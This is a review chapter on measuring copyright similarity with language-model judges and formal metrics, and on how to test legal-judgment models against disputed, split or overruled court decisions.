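Scharrenberg and Sun built PSALM, a system that grades similarity in terms closer to the law's. Its ten evaluators use GPT-5-nano as a judge to compare a source passage with a new text. Six check for signs of infringement, and the other four check for quotation, parody, pastiche and stock material, which may make a similarity lawful.

| Evaluator | Counts most | Counts least |
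|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Vocabulary, sentence structure | Tone |
| Narrative voice | Point of view, closeness to the characters | Addressing the reader |
| Character | Traits, development, relationships | Role, such as mentor |
| Plot | Sequence of events, overall structure | How the threads resolve |
| Scene sequence | What happens in each scene and how | Type of scene |
| World-building | Geography, rules of the invented world | General coherence |
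| Parody | Evoking the original, visible differences | Fair balance of interests |
| Pastiche | Evoking the style, artistic skill | Differences, proportion |
| Quotation | Presence of quotation, legitimate purpose | Earlier publication, fair balance |
| Stock scenes | Genre conventions, stock characters | Common themes, technical necessities |

Each evaluator works the same way. For writing style, for example, GPT-5-nano answers six separate questions. On vocabulary, it is told to compare the range, length and formality of the words and to ignore what the texts are about. It answers each question by choosing one of five phrases, from "clearly different or opposite" to "identical or near-identical".

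A final prompt lists the six answers and gives each a weight. Vocabulary and sentence structure get 20 to 25 percent each, and tone gets about 5 percent. The model then chooses one of five overall grades, worth 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. No program calculates a weighted average, so the percentages serve only as guidance to the model. Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights and the spacing of the grades by judgment. They wanted moves into the extreme grades to count for more, although the step from 0.8 to 1 is smaller than the step from 0.5 to 0.8.

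PSALM should handle the lighthouse texts much better than a word count. The retelling should get high grades for character and plot and a low one for style, and the imitation should get the reverse.

The parody evaluator follows a 2014 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The model judge checks whether the new text evokes the original, is noticeably different from it, and is funny or mocking, and whether the borrowing is proportionate and free of discrimination. For pastiche, it checks for a skilful imitation of the source's style that pays tribute instead of mocking. A good imitation of a novelist's style therefore scores highly on both writing style, where it counts as a sign of infringement, and pastiche, where it counts as a defence.

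PSALM does not combine the ten grades into a verdict, and this matters most for stock scenes. A judge who follows *Altai* removes the stock material and compares what remains, whereas PSALM compares the whole passages and grades their reliance on stock material separately. If two texts get 0.8 for plot and 0.5 for stock scenes, the grades don't show whether the plots match in the stock parts or in the original ones. The plot prompts include an instruction to distinguish generic events from detailed ones, which should help, but the model makes that distinction within a single judgment, so nobody can check it separately.

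Weighting is also a poor fit for some legal tests. A text that does not evoke the original at all cannot be a parody of it, however funny it is, but in a weighted score, a high mark for humour can partly make up for the missing evocation. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge this and suggest adding conditions that a text must meet before the rest of the score counts.

### Llama and the Dutch classics

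Scharrenberg and Sun applied PSALM to a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, before and after training it on literature. They took passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, whose works are out of copyright, and had language models translate them into modern Dutch and English. They used another prompt to generate a request for each passage, which asked for a scene in the style of the work and named its characters or events. This gave about 500 pairs of requests and passages. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the English pairs and another on the Dutch pairs.

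They then tried to remove some of what the models had learned, as a company might after a publisher complains. The method, negative preference optimisation, makes selected answers less likely, while a penalty discourages changes elsewhere. The models were meant to forget roughly 130 pairs and retain roughly 350. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for the works to be forgotten.

| Scores | Before training (English / Dutch) | After fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After unlearning (both languages) |
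|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Character, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Parody, pastiche, quotation and stock scenes | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.24–0.28 |

Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning led the models to appropriate style and structure as well as memorise words. The scores after fine-tuning can't show this, because every English answer on these works and 90 percent of the Dutch ones contained the source passage word for word. A verbatim copy has the same style, characters and plot as its source, so PSALM was bound to give it nearly full marks.

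Unlearning provides a better test, since it eliminated exact copies of these passages. The style and content scores stayed higher than the overlap scores, which Scharrenberg and Sun interpret as stylistic memory that outlasts the wording. But a word-overlap score of 0.12 and a model judge's grade of 0.27 are on different scales, so the gap between them means little. It is more useful to compare the scores after unlearning with those of the untrained models. They were only slightly higher in English, while the difference was larger in Dutch.

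Even that difference may come partly from the prompts. As the set-up is described, the untrained models received requests about abstract themes, while the trained ones received the training requests, which named characters and events. Those details could make even the output of a model that had never seen a book resemble it more closely. An appendix does refer to comparisons on shared prompts, so it is unclear how far this applies. The formal test of whether unlearning had restored the original behaviour doesn't settle the matter, because it used the works that the models were supposed to keep and, judging by the column headings, compared the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones rather than the untrained ones.

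After unlearning, some answers about the works the model was meant to forget were still "very similar" or "near-identical" to the source in character or world-building. These answers are the experiment's most interesting output because they no longer contained the passage itself. A lawyer could compare them with the originals and say whether they still contained anything protected.

### What the validation covered

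Before the experiment, Scharrenberg and Sun checked PSALM on 50 pairs of texts they had made themselves, five for each evaluator, one per grade. GPT-5-nano judged every pair five times. Of the 250 grades it gave, 237 were within 0.2 of the intended grade.

This shows that the model judge follows the prompts fairly consistently. All 13 misses involved pairs in the middle or upper middle of the scale. When the intended grade for character or pastiche was 0.8, the average grade was only 0.64. Scharrenberg and Sun accept that PSALM is better at detecting very high or very low similarity than at deciding borderline cases, but a developer would most want help with the borderline cases.

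No lawyers or literary scholars graded the pairs, and none of the pairs came from a court case. The same people wrote both the definition of "very similar plot" and the example of it. Their protocol also called for revising the prompts of any evaluator that failed the check and running it again, which would tend to fit the prompts to these pairs.

### Whether EU law protects style

PSALM's premise is that EU copyright extends to an author's stylistic choices. Scharrenberg and Sun rely mainly on two rulings of the Court of Justice and academic commentary. In *Infopaq* (2009), the court held that copyright could cover even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article, if the extract expressed the author's own intellectual creation through the choice, sequence and combination of words. In *Cofemel* (2019), a dispute about clothing, it held that an aesthetic effect alone does not qualify a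 design for copyright.

Neither ruling protects a manner of writing apart from a particular text. The court's later furniture decision, *Mio/konektra*, weighs against such protection because it tests for recognisable creative elements. Scharrenberg and Sun list a work's overall impression as a factor that courts weigh, although *Mio/konektra* ruled it out for visual works. They also use the American term "substantial similarity" for the EU standard, and base the stock-scenes evaluator largely on US decisions, including Hand's in *Nichols*.

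Another problem with the writing-style evaluator is that its two most heavily weighted features, vocabulary and sentence structure, come from stylometry, the statistical study of who wrote a text. Stylometry identifies authors by habits they keep from book to book. Such a habit is a poor candidate for a creative element of any one book. Running PSALM on pairs of passages from different books by the same author would show how much of the grade comes from these habits.

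The premise is therefore sound for specific choices in a passage, such as an unusual image or narrative order, but weak for sentence length or formality. The evaluators for plot, character and scenes are better justified because they assess specific incidents and traits and give little weight to generic ones. A developer who used PSALM as a filter and treated every high writing-style grade as a violation would also block lawful imitation.

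### Measuring similarity by description length

In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) take a mathematical approach to US law, asking how much easier it is to describe the later work once the earlier one is available. If a poster takes 10,000 bits to describe from scratch and only 4,000 with a magazine cover available, the cover contributed 6,000 bits.

They define the cost of producing a work y from some available material b as

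LK(y | b) = the smallest possible value of (length of program + log₂ of its running time),

where the program reads b and prints y, or something comparable to it. Length is measured in bits. The running-time term penalises a tiny program that simply tries every possible text until it finds the right one. The "derivation similarity" of a later work y to an original x is then

DerSim(x, y | bg) = LK(y | bg) − LK(y | bg, x).

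The background, bg, contains the unprotected parts of both works and any other relevant material that anyone may use. The score is near zero if the original's protected parts don't help describe y. If y is an exact copy of x, the score is roughly the full complexity of describing y.

No algorithm can calculate the smallest possible value in general, so Scheffler and colleagues propose a contest between the parties. Each side submits the lowest-value program they can find that produces the later work. The copyright owner's program has access to the original, while the defendant's must work without the original's protected parts. A judge runs both programs and compares their values. There is no fixed threshold for infringement, so courts would have to choose one.

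Unlike edit distance, this definition can detect copying that changes nearly all the words. If someone translates a novel into French by machine, the two texts share very few words, but anyone with the original and a translation program can reproduce the French version with almost no further effort. The derivation similarity is therefore very high.

The definition also gives the right answer when copied words are free for anyone to use. Scheffler and colleagues apply it to *Feist*, the telephone directory case. Rural's directory had about 7,700 listings. Feist's had 46,878, and 1,309 of them were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. A search for matching text would flag all 1,309.

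In the formal version, the background contains all of Rural's unprotected listings, along with every name and number in the state. Each party's program must specify which of those entries appear in Feist's book. That list is equally long for both, so the two programs are almost equally complex and the score is close to zero, which is consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling.

The method matches the court's decision in all six cases that Scheffler and colleagues work through. But the defendant won all six, so a formula that always returned zero would have matched them too. The analysis also relies heavily on the courts' own findings. In *Altai*, for instance, it assumes that everything in the rewritten program was either unprotected or unlike ADAPTER, because the judges had found this. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that courts would still have to separate protected expression from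 ideas, and that the formula would only help with the comparison afterwards.

The measure helps least with copying like the lighthouse retelling. Suppose a rewritten novel has 80,000 words, all new, and borrows a plot that could be summarized in 1,000. At about 12 bits per word, a rough figure for English, the novel takes 960,000 bits to describe and the plot 12,000. Access to the original therefore saves little more than 1 percent, and slightly better compression by either party could shift the result by that much. Scheffler and colleagues note that their measure works badly when the descriptions with and without access to the original are both long. The owner can respond by conceding everything except the disputed part.

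The parties could also describe each novel as a list of incidents, without its wording, so that the plot would dominate the score. Scheffler and colleagues do something similar for a dispute over jewelled bee-shaped pins, reducing each pin to the type, size, colour and arrangement of its jewels. But deciding how detailed the list of incidents should be means choosing a level in Hand's series of abstractions, and the formula cannot determine that level.

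### Guarantees that take similarity as given

Some computer scientists want to prove in advance that a generative model will not lead its users to infringe. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) borrows the engineering idea of a clean room, in which people design a product without seeing the one they might otherwise copy. Altai similarly had staff who had never seen ADAPTER rewrite its program.

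The definition compares a user's chance of copying in two settings. In the clean room, the user works with a model whose training data included neither a given copyrighted work nor anything derived from it. In the real world, the same user works with the actual model. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who copies with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ in the real world. Such a method protects a careful user from copying a book by accident, but not someone who pastes in a chapter and asks the model to continue it.

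Cohen wanted to fix an earlier definition, near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023. It limits how much more likely a model is to produce a given output than a "safe" model trained without the copyrighted work. Cohen proves that a model can meet this definition and still let a user recover its training data word for word, because many prompts can each reveal a little of it. For one of the main algorithms, a single prompt containing only a work's unprotected ideas can be enough.

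Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one item in the data can affect the model, can meet the new definition under strict conditions. A smaller ε means a tighter limit. If the training data contain at most one item derived from each copyrighted work, Cohen shows that κ is roughly e^ε × β × N, where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data give access to. With ε = 1 and 1,000 such works, a user whose chance of copying in the clean room (β) is one in a million has at most about a 0.3 percent chance in practice (κ). Large models train on far more works than that, and the bound grows in proportion.

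None of this shows where infringement begins. The definition refers to SubSim(w), the set of all works substantially similar to a work w, and Cohen takes that set from the law without computing it. The proofs hold however broad or narrow the set is, even if it contains only w itself. In that case, the guarantee would not cover the lighthouse retelling. Under a very broad reading, SubSim(w) could include the baker, and then almost no user would count as blameless.

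A developer would face the legal question again when preparing the data, because keeping only one item derived from each copyrighted work requires deciding whether a parody, a plot summary or a piece of fan fiction is derived from it.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, see the same obstacle in any method that limits similar outputs. It needs a definition of substantial similarity that a program can apply, and a poor definition will either miss infringement or suppress lawful writing. They suggest that courts also examine how developers trained a model, for example whether giving some sources extra weight made it memorise more.

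### Tests against courts and ordinary listeners

The obvious way to check an automated judge is to give it works from decided cases and see whether it agrees with the courts. Very few published studies do anything like this, and the closest concern melodies, not language models.

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes close in method but not in evidence. It uses GPT-4o to apply the three steps from *Altai* to pairs of images. The model describes each image's composition, colours and themes, removes whatever it classes as unprotected by copyright, and compares the rest. Three copies of the model debate the score for up to five rounds, and a fourth gives the final answer.

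CopyJudge agreed with human raters on 75.7 percent of 4,000 image pairs. The raters had scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as infringement. The results for the other methods imply that about 27 percent of the pairs met that threshold, so always answering "no" would have been right about 73 percent of the time. On a random sample of 200 of these pairs, GPT-4o alone averaged 73.7 percent and the full system averaged 78.5 percent.

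CopyJudge did much better on 120 images based on ten famous cartoon characters and ten artworks, scoring 92 percent on the characters and 93 percent on the artworks. Simple pixel comparison scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. But Liu and colleagues picked the infringing and non-infringing examples themselves, and GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included the characters. No court had ruled on any of the images. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), a similar project, acknowledges that its labels may not match the legal standard.

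Liu and colleagues also used CopyJudge to reduce infringement, by having a model rewrite image prompts until the score fell. For the artworks, the average score dropped from 0.76 to 0.42. Because CopyJudge both guided the rewriting and measured the result, the drop does not show whether a court would also find less infringement.

Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018) measured the percentage of matching notes in the melodies from 20 music copyright disputes that courts had decided. A cut-off of 50 percent gave the same result as the court in 16 cases (80 percent). Always predicting no infringement would have been right in 13 (65 percent). The decisions in the four cases the cut-off got wrong depended on other factors, such as the lyrics or whether the defendant had had access to the earlier song.

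*Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) doubled the number of disputes and added 51 human listeners. The listeners' judgments of the full recordings matched the court's decision 83 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the best algorithm, a difference of about three cases. In these studies, the listeners are the closest equivalent to a jury applying the Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test, though they heard no evidence or arguments from lawyers.

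Unlike an algorithm that compares musical notes, a language model may have learned from its training data who won a lawsuit, so testing it on Steinberg's cover and the film poster would reveal little about its judgment. A tester could use disputes that courts decided after the model's training ended, although there are only a few of those each year. A tester could also alter the works, for example by removing Steinberg's buildings and lettering from the poster and leaving only the whimsical drawing style. If the model still found infringement, it would be either repeating the known outcome or treating style as protected by copyright.

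## What counts as a correct answer when the law is disputed or changing

Court decisions are an imperfect answer key for testing a model on decided disputes. Another judge might have reached a different result, and the disputes in the law reports may not resemble the ones the model will handle.

### Which disputes reach a judge

Many people who quarrel over copyright settle before any court rules. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes left over are not a random sample. In their model, each dispute is a point on a line and the legal standard is another point. The plaintiff wins every dispute on one side of the standard and loses every dispute on the other. Both parties know where the standard is but can only estimate where their own dispute lies. They go to trial when

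P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J,

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C and S are the combined costs of a trial and of a settlement, and J is the sum at stake.

Suppose that $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides together $20,000 more than settling. They go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. A plaintiff who places the dispute exactly on the standard expects to win half the time. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation (roughly, one typical error) less favourable to the plaintiff, the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both estimates move two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, the chances fall to about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, and the parties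 settle. In this example, the same disagreement about the facts leads to trial only when the case is close.

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction was that the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches 50 percent as the parties' estimates improve, whatever the legal rule, provided both sides have equal amounts at stake. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved this under the model's assumptions. But the prediction describes a limit, and real litigation is some way from it. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee) notes that Priest and Klein took the American settlement rate to be about 99 percent, while later research puts it nearer two thirds. Other economists objected that one party often knows more than the other. A doctor who knows she made a mistake will accept an offer that a blameless doctor would refuse, so plaintiffs win fewer trials than they would if nobody settled.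 Steven Shavell showed that any plaintiff win rate is possible under such assumptions.

The broader claim that trials are unrepresentative has held up better. Klerman and Lee's best evidence is a study in which experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the others. At these rates, if 600 of 1,000 claims involved an error, about 60 of those and 92 of the other 400 would reach trial. A model trained on the trials would learn that most claims involved no error, when most did. The main contrary finding is in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018). In New York closing statements, the average settlement was very close to the average judgment, which suggests that selection may be small or absent. However,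 Helland, Klerman and Lee also showed that models of litigation with selection could produce the same data.

Decided cases are therefore better evidence of where the law's limits are than of how often people exceed them. A chatbot gets thousands of requests for a story in somebody's style that would never lead to a lawsuit.

### Judges and jurors who would have decided differently

A single outcome also doesn't show how close the decision was. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) collects the judges' votes on 17,604 alleged violations at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges split on only about 7 percent of them, and roughly 60 percent of the split votes in seven-judge chambers were six to one. Judges disagreed more when the applicant was vulnerable or the accused country ranked as highly democratic. They disagreed slightly less in cases the court lists as key,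 perhaps because it prefers to promote decisions with broad support. Selecting key cases would therefore not help a developer find contested ones.

Copyright presents a further difficulty when a jury decides whether two works are too similar. The jurors are supposed to compare only the works, but they have usually already heard how the original was created and how the defendant used it. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) tested whether people can ignore that information.

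In their first experiment, 152 people rated the similarity of eight pairs of images on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone was instructed to judge only the works themselves. The experimenters told one group that the second artist had copied the first, and told the other group that the second artist had not known of the earlier work. The average rating was 4.61 in the first group and 4.28 in the second. Two pairs of rugs produced much of the difference. Without them, the difference was no longer statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.068).

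In the second experiment, 493 participants rated the similarity of a single pair of images from 1 to 10, knowing that one was a copy of the other. Some read that the original photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, and others that it had taken ten minutes. The average rating was 7.2 in the two-month group and 6.7 in the ten-minute group, and the share who called the images nearly identical (9 or 10) was 29 percent and 20 percent respectively. American copyright law gives no weight to hard work, as *Feist* established for telephone directories, so this information should not have affected the ratings. Telling other participants that the copy had cut sales of the original by over 60 percent had no detectable effect, but Balganesh and colleagues stopped recruiting for that comparison early, with 141 people, so they could have missed a small one.

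Jurors take longer than online raters and hear far more, so the effect may not carry over to trials. If it does, some verdicts depend on facts that are in neither work and that the law tells jurors to ignore. A model would need the trial evidence as well as the two pictures to predict that part of the verdict, and in learning to predict it, the model would learn the jurors' mistake.

### Scoring a model when judges split

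Suppose a tester grades a model's answer against the ruling of one judge, picked at random from judges who know the law. If 60 percent of those judges would find copying in a particular dispute, "copying" is the model's best answer, but it will be marked wrong 40 percent of the time.

Asking the model for a probability helps. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If the model states a probability p of copying, its average cost in this dispute is

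0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p² = 0.24 + (p − 0.6)².

| Stated probability of copying | Average Brier cost | Verdict matches a random judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.0 | 0.60 | 40% |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the first three rows, but the Brier score can. It rewards honest probabilities even if the tester has only one verdict for each dispute, but it needs many disputes because the differences can be small. Here, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, only 0.01 worse on average than a model that gives the exact split.

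The right probability also depends on whether the model is predicting one judge's vote or a court's decision. If three judges vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of finding copying, the majority finds it about 65 percent of the time. With seven judges, the figure is 71 percent. Real judges talk to each other, so the true numbers will differ, but a model should usually be more confident when it predicts a court than when it predicts a single judge.

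Followers of Dworkin might object that the law has a right answer even in hard cases. On that view, a 60–40 split only shows that many judges are wrong, and rewarding a model for matching the split rewards it for reproducing their errors. This is a fair objection to grading the probability alone. The verdict needs a grade too, and a tester can have lawyers grade the model's argument for it. But the stated uncertainty still needs a grade, because someone deciding whether to publish a poster needs to know the risk of losing, which they can't learn from a brilliant argument for the losing side.

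### Whether models hesitate where people disagree

Xu and colleagues compared a model's confidence with the judges' votes. They trained LegalBERT, a small, older type of language model, to predict violations from the facts of each case. It scored 69 out of a possible 100 on cases where the judges had been unanimous and 54 on cases where they had split, so the cases that divided the judges were also harder for the model. But among the split cases, the model's difficulty with a case had almost no relation to how divided the judges were (a correlation of −0.07).

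They then tried to bring the model's probabilities closer to the votes. Training on the vote shares instead of the final outcomes barely helped. A standard correction that lowers a model's confidence across the board cut the average distance between its probabilities and the votes from 41 to 28 points out of 100 on split cases, but raised it from 25 to 37 on unanimous ones. The correction had made the model less confident on all cases, which would have looked like an improvement in a test that covered only contested cases.

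Newer models do better on a related task. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people with legal training answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the author applied rules strictly or weighed consequences. All ten models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered "unknown" or "hard to say" more often when the readers split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. This is encouraging, though the questions were about how to read an opinion, not who should win.

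Outside law, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compares small models' stated confidence with the agreement of trained graders of students' work. The graders split two to one on 213 of the 2,100 decisions. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Claude Haiku had been more confident in the right one about 88 percent of the time when the graders were unanimous and 62 percent when they split, where guessing would give 50 percent. Part of that drop reflects the grading rather than the model, since a two-to-one majority is an unreliable way to define "right".

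Averages easily hide such cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) covers tests that use model judges to grade software. For summaries of code, overall agreement among human raters seemed good, at 0.50 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the most contested 3 to 12 percent of items, agreement was around zero or below. If contested cases are as rare in a legal test as split votes are in Strasbourg, a model could get nearly all of them wrong and still score over 90 percent.

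### Building a sound test

Anyone testing a model on real judgments has to make sure it did not learn the outcomes in training. Zheng and colleagues gave models the facts and the disputed question from 110 Supreme Court cases, each with a dissent, without saying which judge's answer they wanted. The models gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time, while always choosing the more common answer would have been right 57 percent of the time. All the cases were decided by June 2025, before the companies released these models, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the results.

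Using later cases solves that problem but leaves another. Courts write judgments after they know who won, so the wording can give away the result. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using a language model's summaries of the judgments. They identified 200 three-word phrases that seemed to give away the result, such as "respondents failed to". These made up 4 percent of the phrases their model could use. A simple classifier given only these phrases outperformed doctoral students in employment law who had read the summaries. The choice of phrases was rough, and a law professor who checked a sample agreed with the program's labels only about half the time. But when Watson and colleagues removed the phrases and retrained the model, performance hardly fell, so the summaries also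 contained legitimate evidence. Researchers could reduce the leakage by using briefs and claim forms filed before the decision, where they can get them.

Posner and Saran avoided both problems by using experimental cases. They note that published opinions leave out the factual record and usually some of the briefs. An invented case also lets the tester change one fact at a time. Some changes should reverse the result, as moving the accident from Kansas to Nebraska did under Wyoming's rule. Others should not affect it, as swapping the paramedic and the drug dealer should not have.

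For the style line, a tester could start from the version of the two-picture dispute that precedent A decides in the owner's favor. If the tester removes the copied composition and leaves only the genre convention, the answer should change. It should stay the same if the photographer spent two months instead of ten minutes, or if the artist is famous. The tester should give credit only when the model gets both versions of a pair right. Otherwise, a model that always finds copying would earn half marks on the pairs where the answer should change.

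Adding many differences of detail makes the outcome contested, so the tester needs to survey lawyers. If six out of ten copyright lawyers find copying, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the true share of lawyers who would find copying could easily be 45 or 75 percent. With a hundred lawyers, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Hiring that many lawyers is expensive, which is probably the main reason such tests are rare.

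| Study | Outcome unknown to the model | Facts altered | Settled and contested cases scored separately | Graded on stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner and Saran, car accident | Yes | Yes, both kinds | No | No |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, split appeals | Partly (names changed) | No | Contested only | No |
| Xu and colleagues, human rights | Partly (later cases, but facts from judgments) | No | Yes | Yes |
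| Zheng and colleagues, Supreme Court | No | No | Only for reading opinions | Only a "hard to say" option |

None of the four studies meets every condition, and none concerns copyright. Posner and Saran's design comes closest to testing whether a model follows settled law. Xu and colleagues' design is the better guide to scoring contested cases, but it needs to be repeated on a current model.

### Recognising that a precedent is dead

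An answer key can also go out of date when a court overrules an earlier decision. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models notice this. They supplied whole Supreme Court opinions, with a median length of 17,607 words, from 236 pairs of cases in which a majority had expressly overruled a precedent. In the older benchmark *LegalBench* (2023), models only had to say whether a short excerpt overruled an earlier decision.

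Models had to name every case that an opinion overruled, confirm that it overruled a particular case, and answer a trick question in which the older case supposedly overruled the newer one.

| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
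| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases for 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling for only 100, so for at least 73 pairs it did not confirm an overruling it had identified in the same opinion. It answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly denied the overruling 5 times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and wrongly denied it 55 times. GPT-5's errors are worse for a developer cleaning up a case base, because an "unknown" prompts somebody to check, while a wrong denial leaves an overruled case in use.

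GPT-5 also did much better on recent opinions. It named the overruled cases in 82 percent of pairs since 1954 but in only 6 of the 17 (35 percent) from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of old legal language in its training data.

In every pair of cases in the yes-or-no tasks, the later case overruled the earlier one, so a program that compared only the dates would have scored 100 percent on both tasks. A harder test would include later opinions that discuss an earlier case at length but only distinguish it. All five models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but the test omits the most awkward changes in law. For example, the Ninth Circuit kept the phrase "total concept and feel" for decades while changing how judges applied it, and no opinion announced that change as an overruling.

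### Updating a case base and a fine-tuned model

If a court replaces a test outright, as the Ninth Circuit may do with the intrinsic test now under review in *Sedlik*, a developer whose model retrieves cases from a database can add the new ruling the same day. Deciding which old cases to remove takes longer. A case that depended on a jury's impression of overall feel may lose its force as precedent, while *Yonay*, which the judges decided under the extrinsic test, might remain valid. Sorting the cases is much easier if each entry records its date, its court and the test that the judges applied.

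Retrieval can also keep a new ruling from changing the model's answer if the 15 nearest cases vote on the outcome, as in Chen and Zhang's method. On the day after the change, the store would contain one case under the new test and decades of cases under the old one. Unless the developer filters out the old cases, they will outvote the new one, perhaps fourteen to one.

When a legal test changes, the developer of a fine-tuned model has to write examples that apply the new test, train the model on them, and check that it does not revert to the old test when a user words the request differently. But the model answers without searching, so it cannot miss the new test because a search ranked it too low.

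Developers can combine fine-tuning, for habits of reasoning that change slowly, with retrieval, for the current law. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated legal knowledge bases, one for each jurisdiction, that a system consults as it answers. Models may well defer to this material even when it is out of date, as GPT-5 did with the Kansas law in Posner and Saran's car-accident file.

### Whose decisions bind a privately run model

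A copyright ruling binds the parties and guides lower courts. It places no duty on a language model, which is not a legal person. The model's developer and users can be liable, so the developer chooses which decisions to build into the model and how much weight to give them.

Kolt and colleagues argue for relying on courts. In a democracy, public institutions make law through procedures people can see and challenge, whereas companies write their own alignment policies with little outside scrutiny. Court decisions also include reasons and can be appealed. But courts hear only the disputes that somebody could afford to bring, they take years to decide, and they disagree across jurisdictions. Kolt and colleagues themselves treat the law as a minimum, so a company can still hold its model to a higher standard.

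A company could instead have its own panel decide hard requests and treat those decisions as precedent. The panel would be fast and could rule on requests that would never reach a court, such as one for a bedtime story. But the company would have a financial interest in refusing, because a wrongful refusal costs it little and a lawsuit could cost a great deal. The artist whose work is at stake would have no way to appeal. Ranking the panel below the courts, as a legal system ranks its own tribunals, would limit the damage on questions a court has decided, but not on the undecided questions that would make up most of the panel's work.

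The model's own past answers are the most tempting source of precedent because they are free and plentiful. Following them would treat like users alike and make the model easier to predict, but it would also make answers first given by chance permanent. In the dispute that 60 percent of judges would call copying, suppose the model's first answer has the same odds and the model follows that answer from then on. There is then a 40 percent chance that every later user gets the minority view. The effect would spread to neighbouring disputes, since under the reason model one decision in an open case can settle several others. A chatbot could also produce more answers in a day than courts produce in a century, so a search for the nearest precedents would soon return only the model's own answers.

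Judges' early mistakes also spread, but a losing party can appeal, and an opposing lawyer will attack the precedent in the next case. In a chat with a user, nobody argues for the artist. A developer who wants consistency could add an answer to the case base only after a person has reviewed it, label it as the company's own, and let any court decision override it.

### When to decline or refer

An unsure model can answer anyway, decline, or send the question to a person. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured how often models decline when they should. Models read a passage from a court opinion with the holding of a cited case blanked out, and either chose the missing holding from five candidates or answered "none of these". In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer.

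When the right holding was not among the options, six generative models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of items. Most of these models were small and cheap and ran with little or no reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, wrongly picked a holding in 30 percent of these items. But when the right holding was there, Jev chose "none" in 26 percent of items, while each generative model did so in fewer than 8 percent.

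Compared with Gemini, Jev avoided about 130 wrong picks where no holding was right, but added more than 660 needless abstentions. Counting only those, Jev is the better choice if a wrong citation is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary check by a lawyer. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of that ratio in legal research. In general, if a wrong answer is k times as bad as a referral, the model should refer a question whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/k. At 60 percent confidence, it should refer if k is above 2.5. If k is 10, it should refer any question on which it is less than 90 percent confident.

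The rule assumes that the person can resolve the doubt. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) distinguishes a model's ignorance of what experts think from disagreement among the experts. A stated probability of 0.6 could reflect either. A lawyer who knows the cases can supply what the model doesn't know. But if lawyers are split 60–40, consulting one of them replaces a probability that reflects the split with one person's opinion, and only a court can settle the point. It is more useful then to send a person the decision about risk. For example, the publisher, not the model, should decide whether a 40 percent chance of winning is good enough, possibly with counsel's help.

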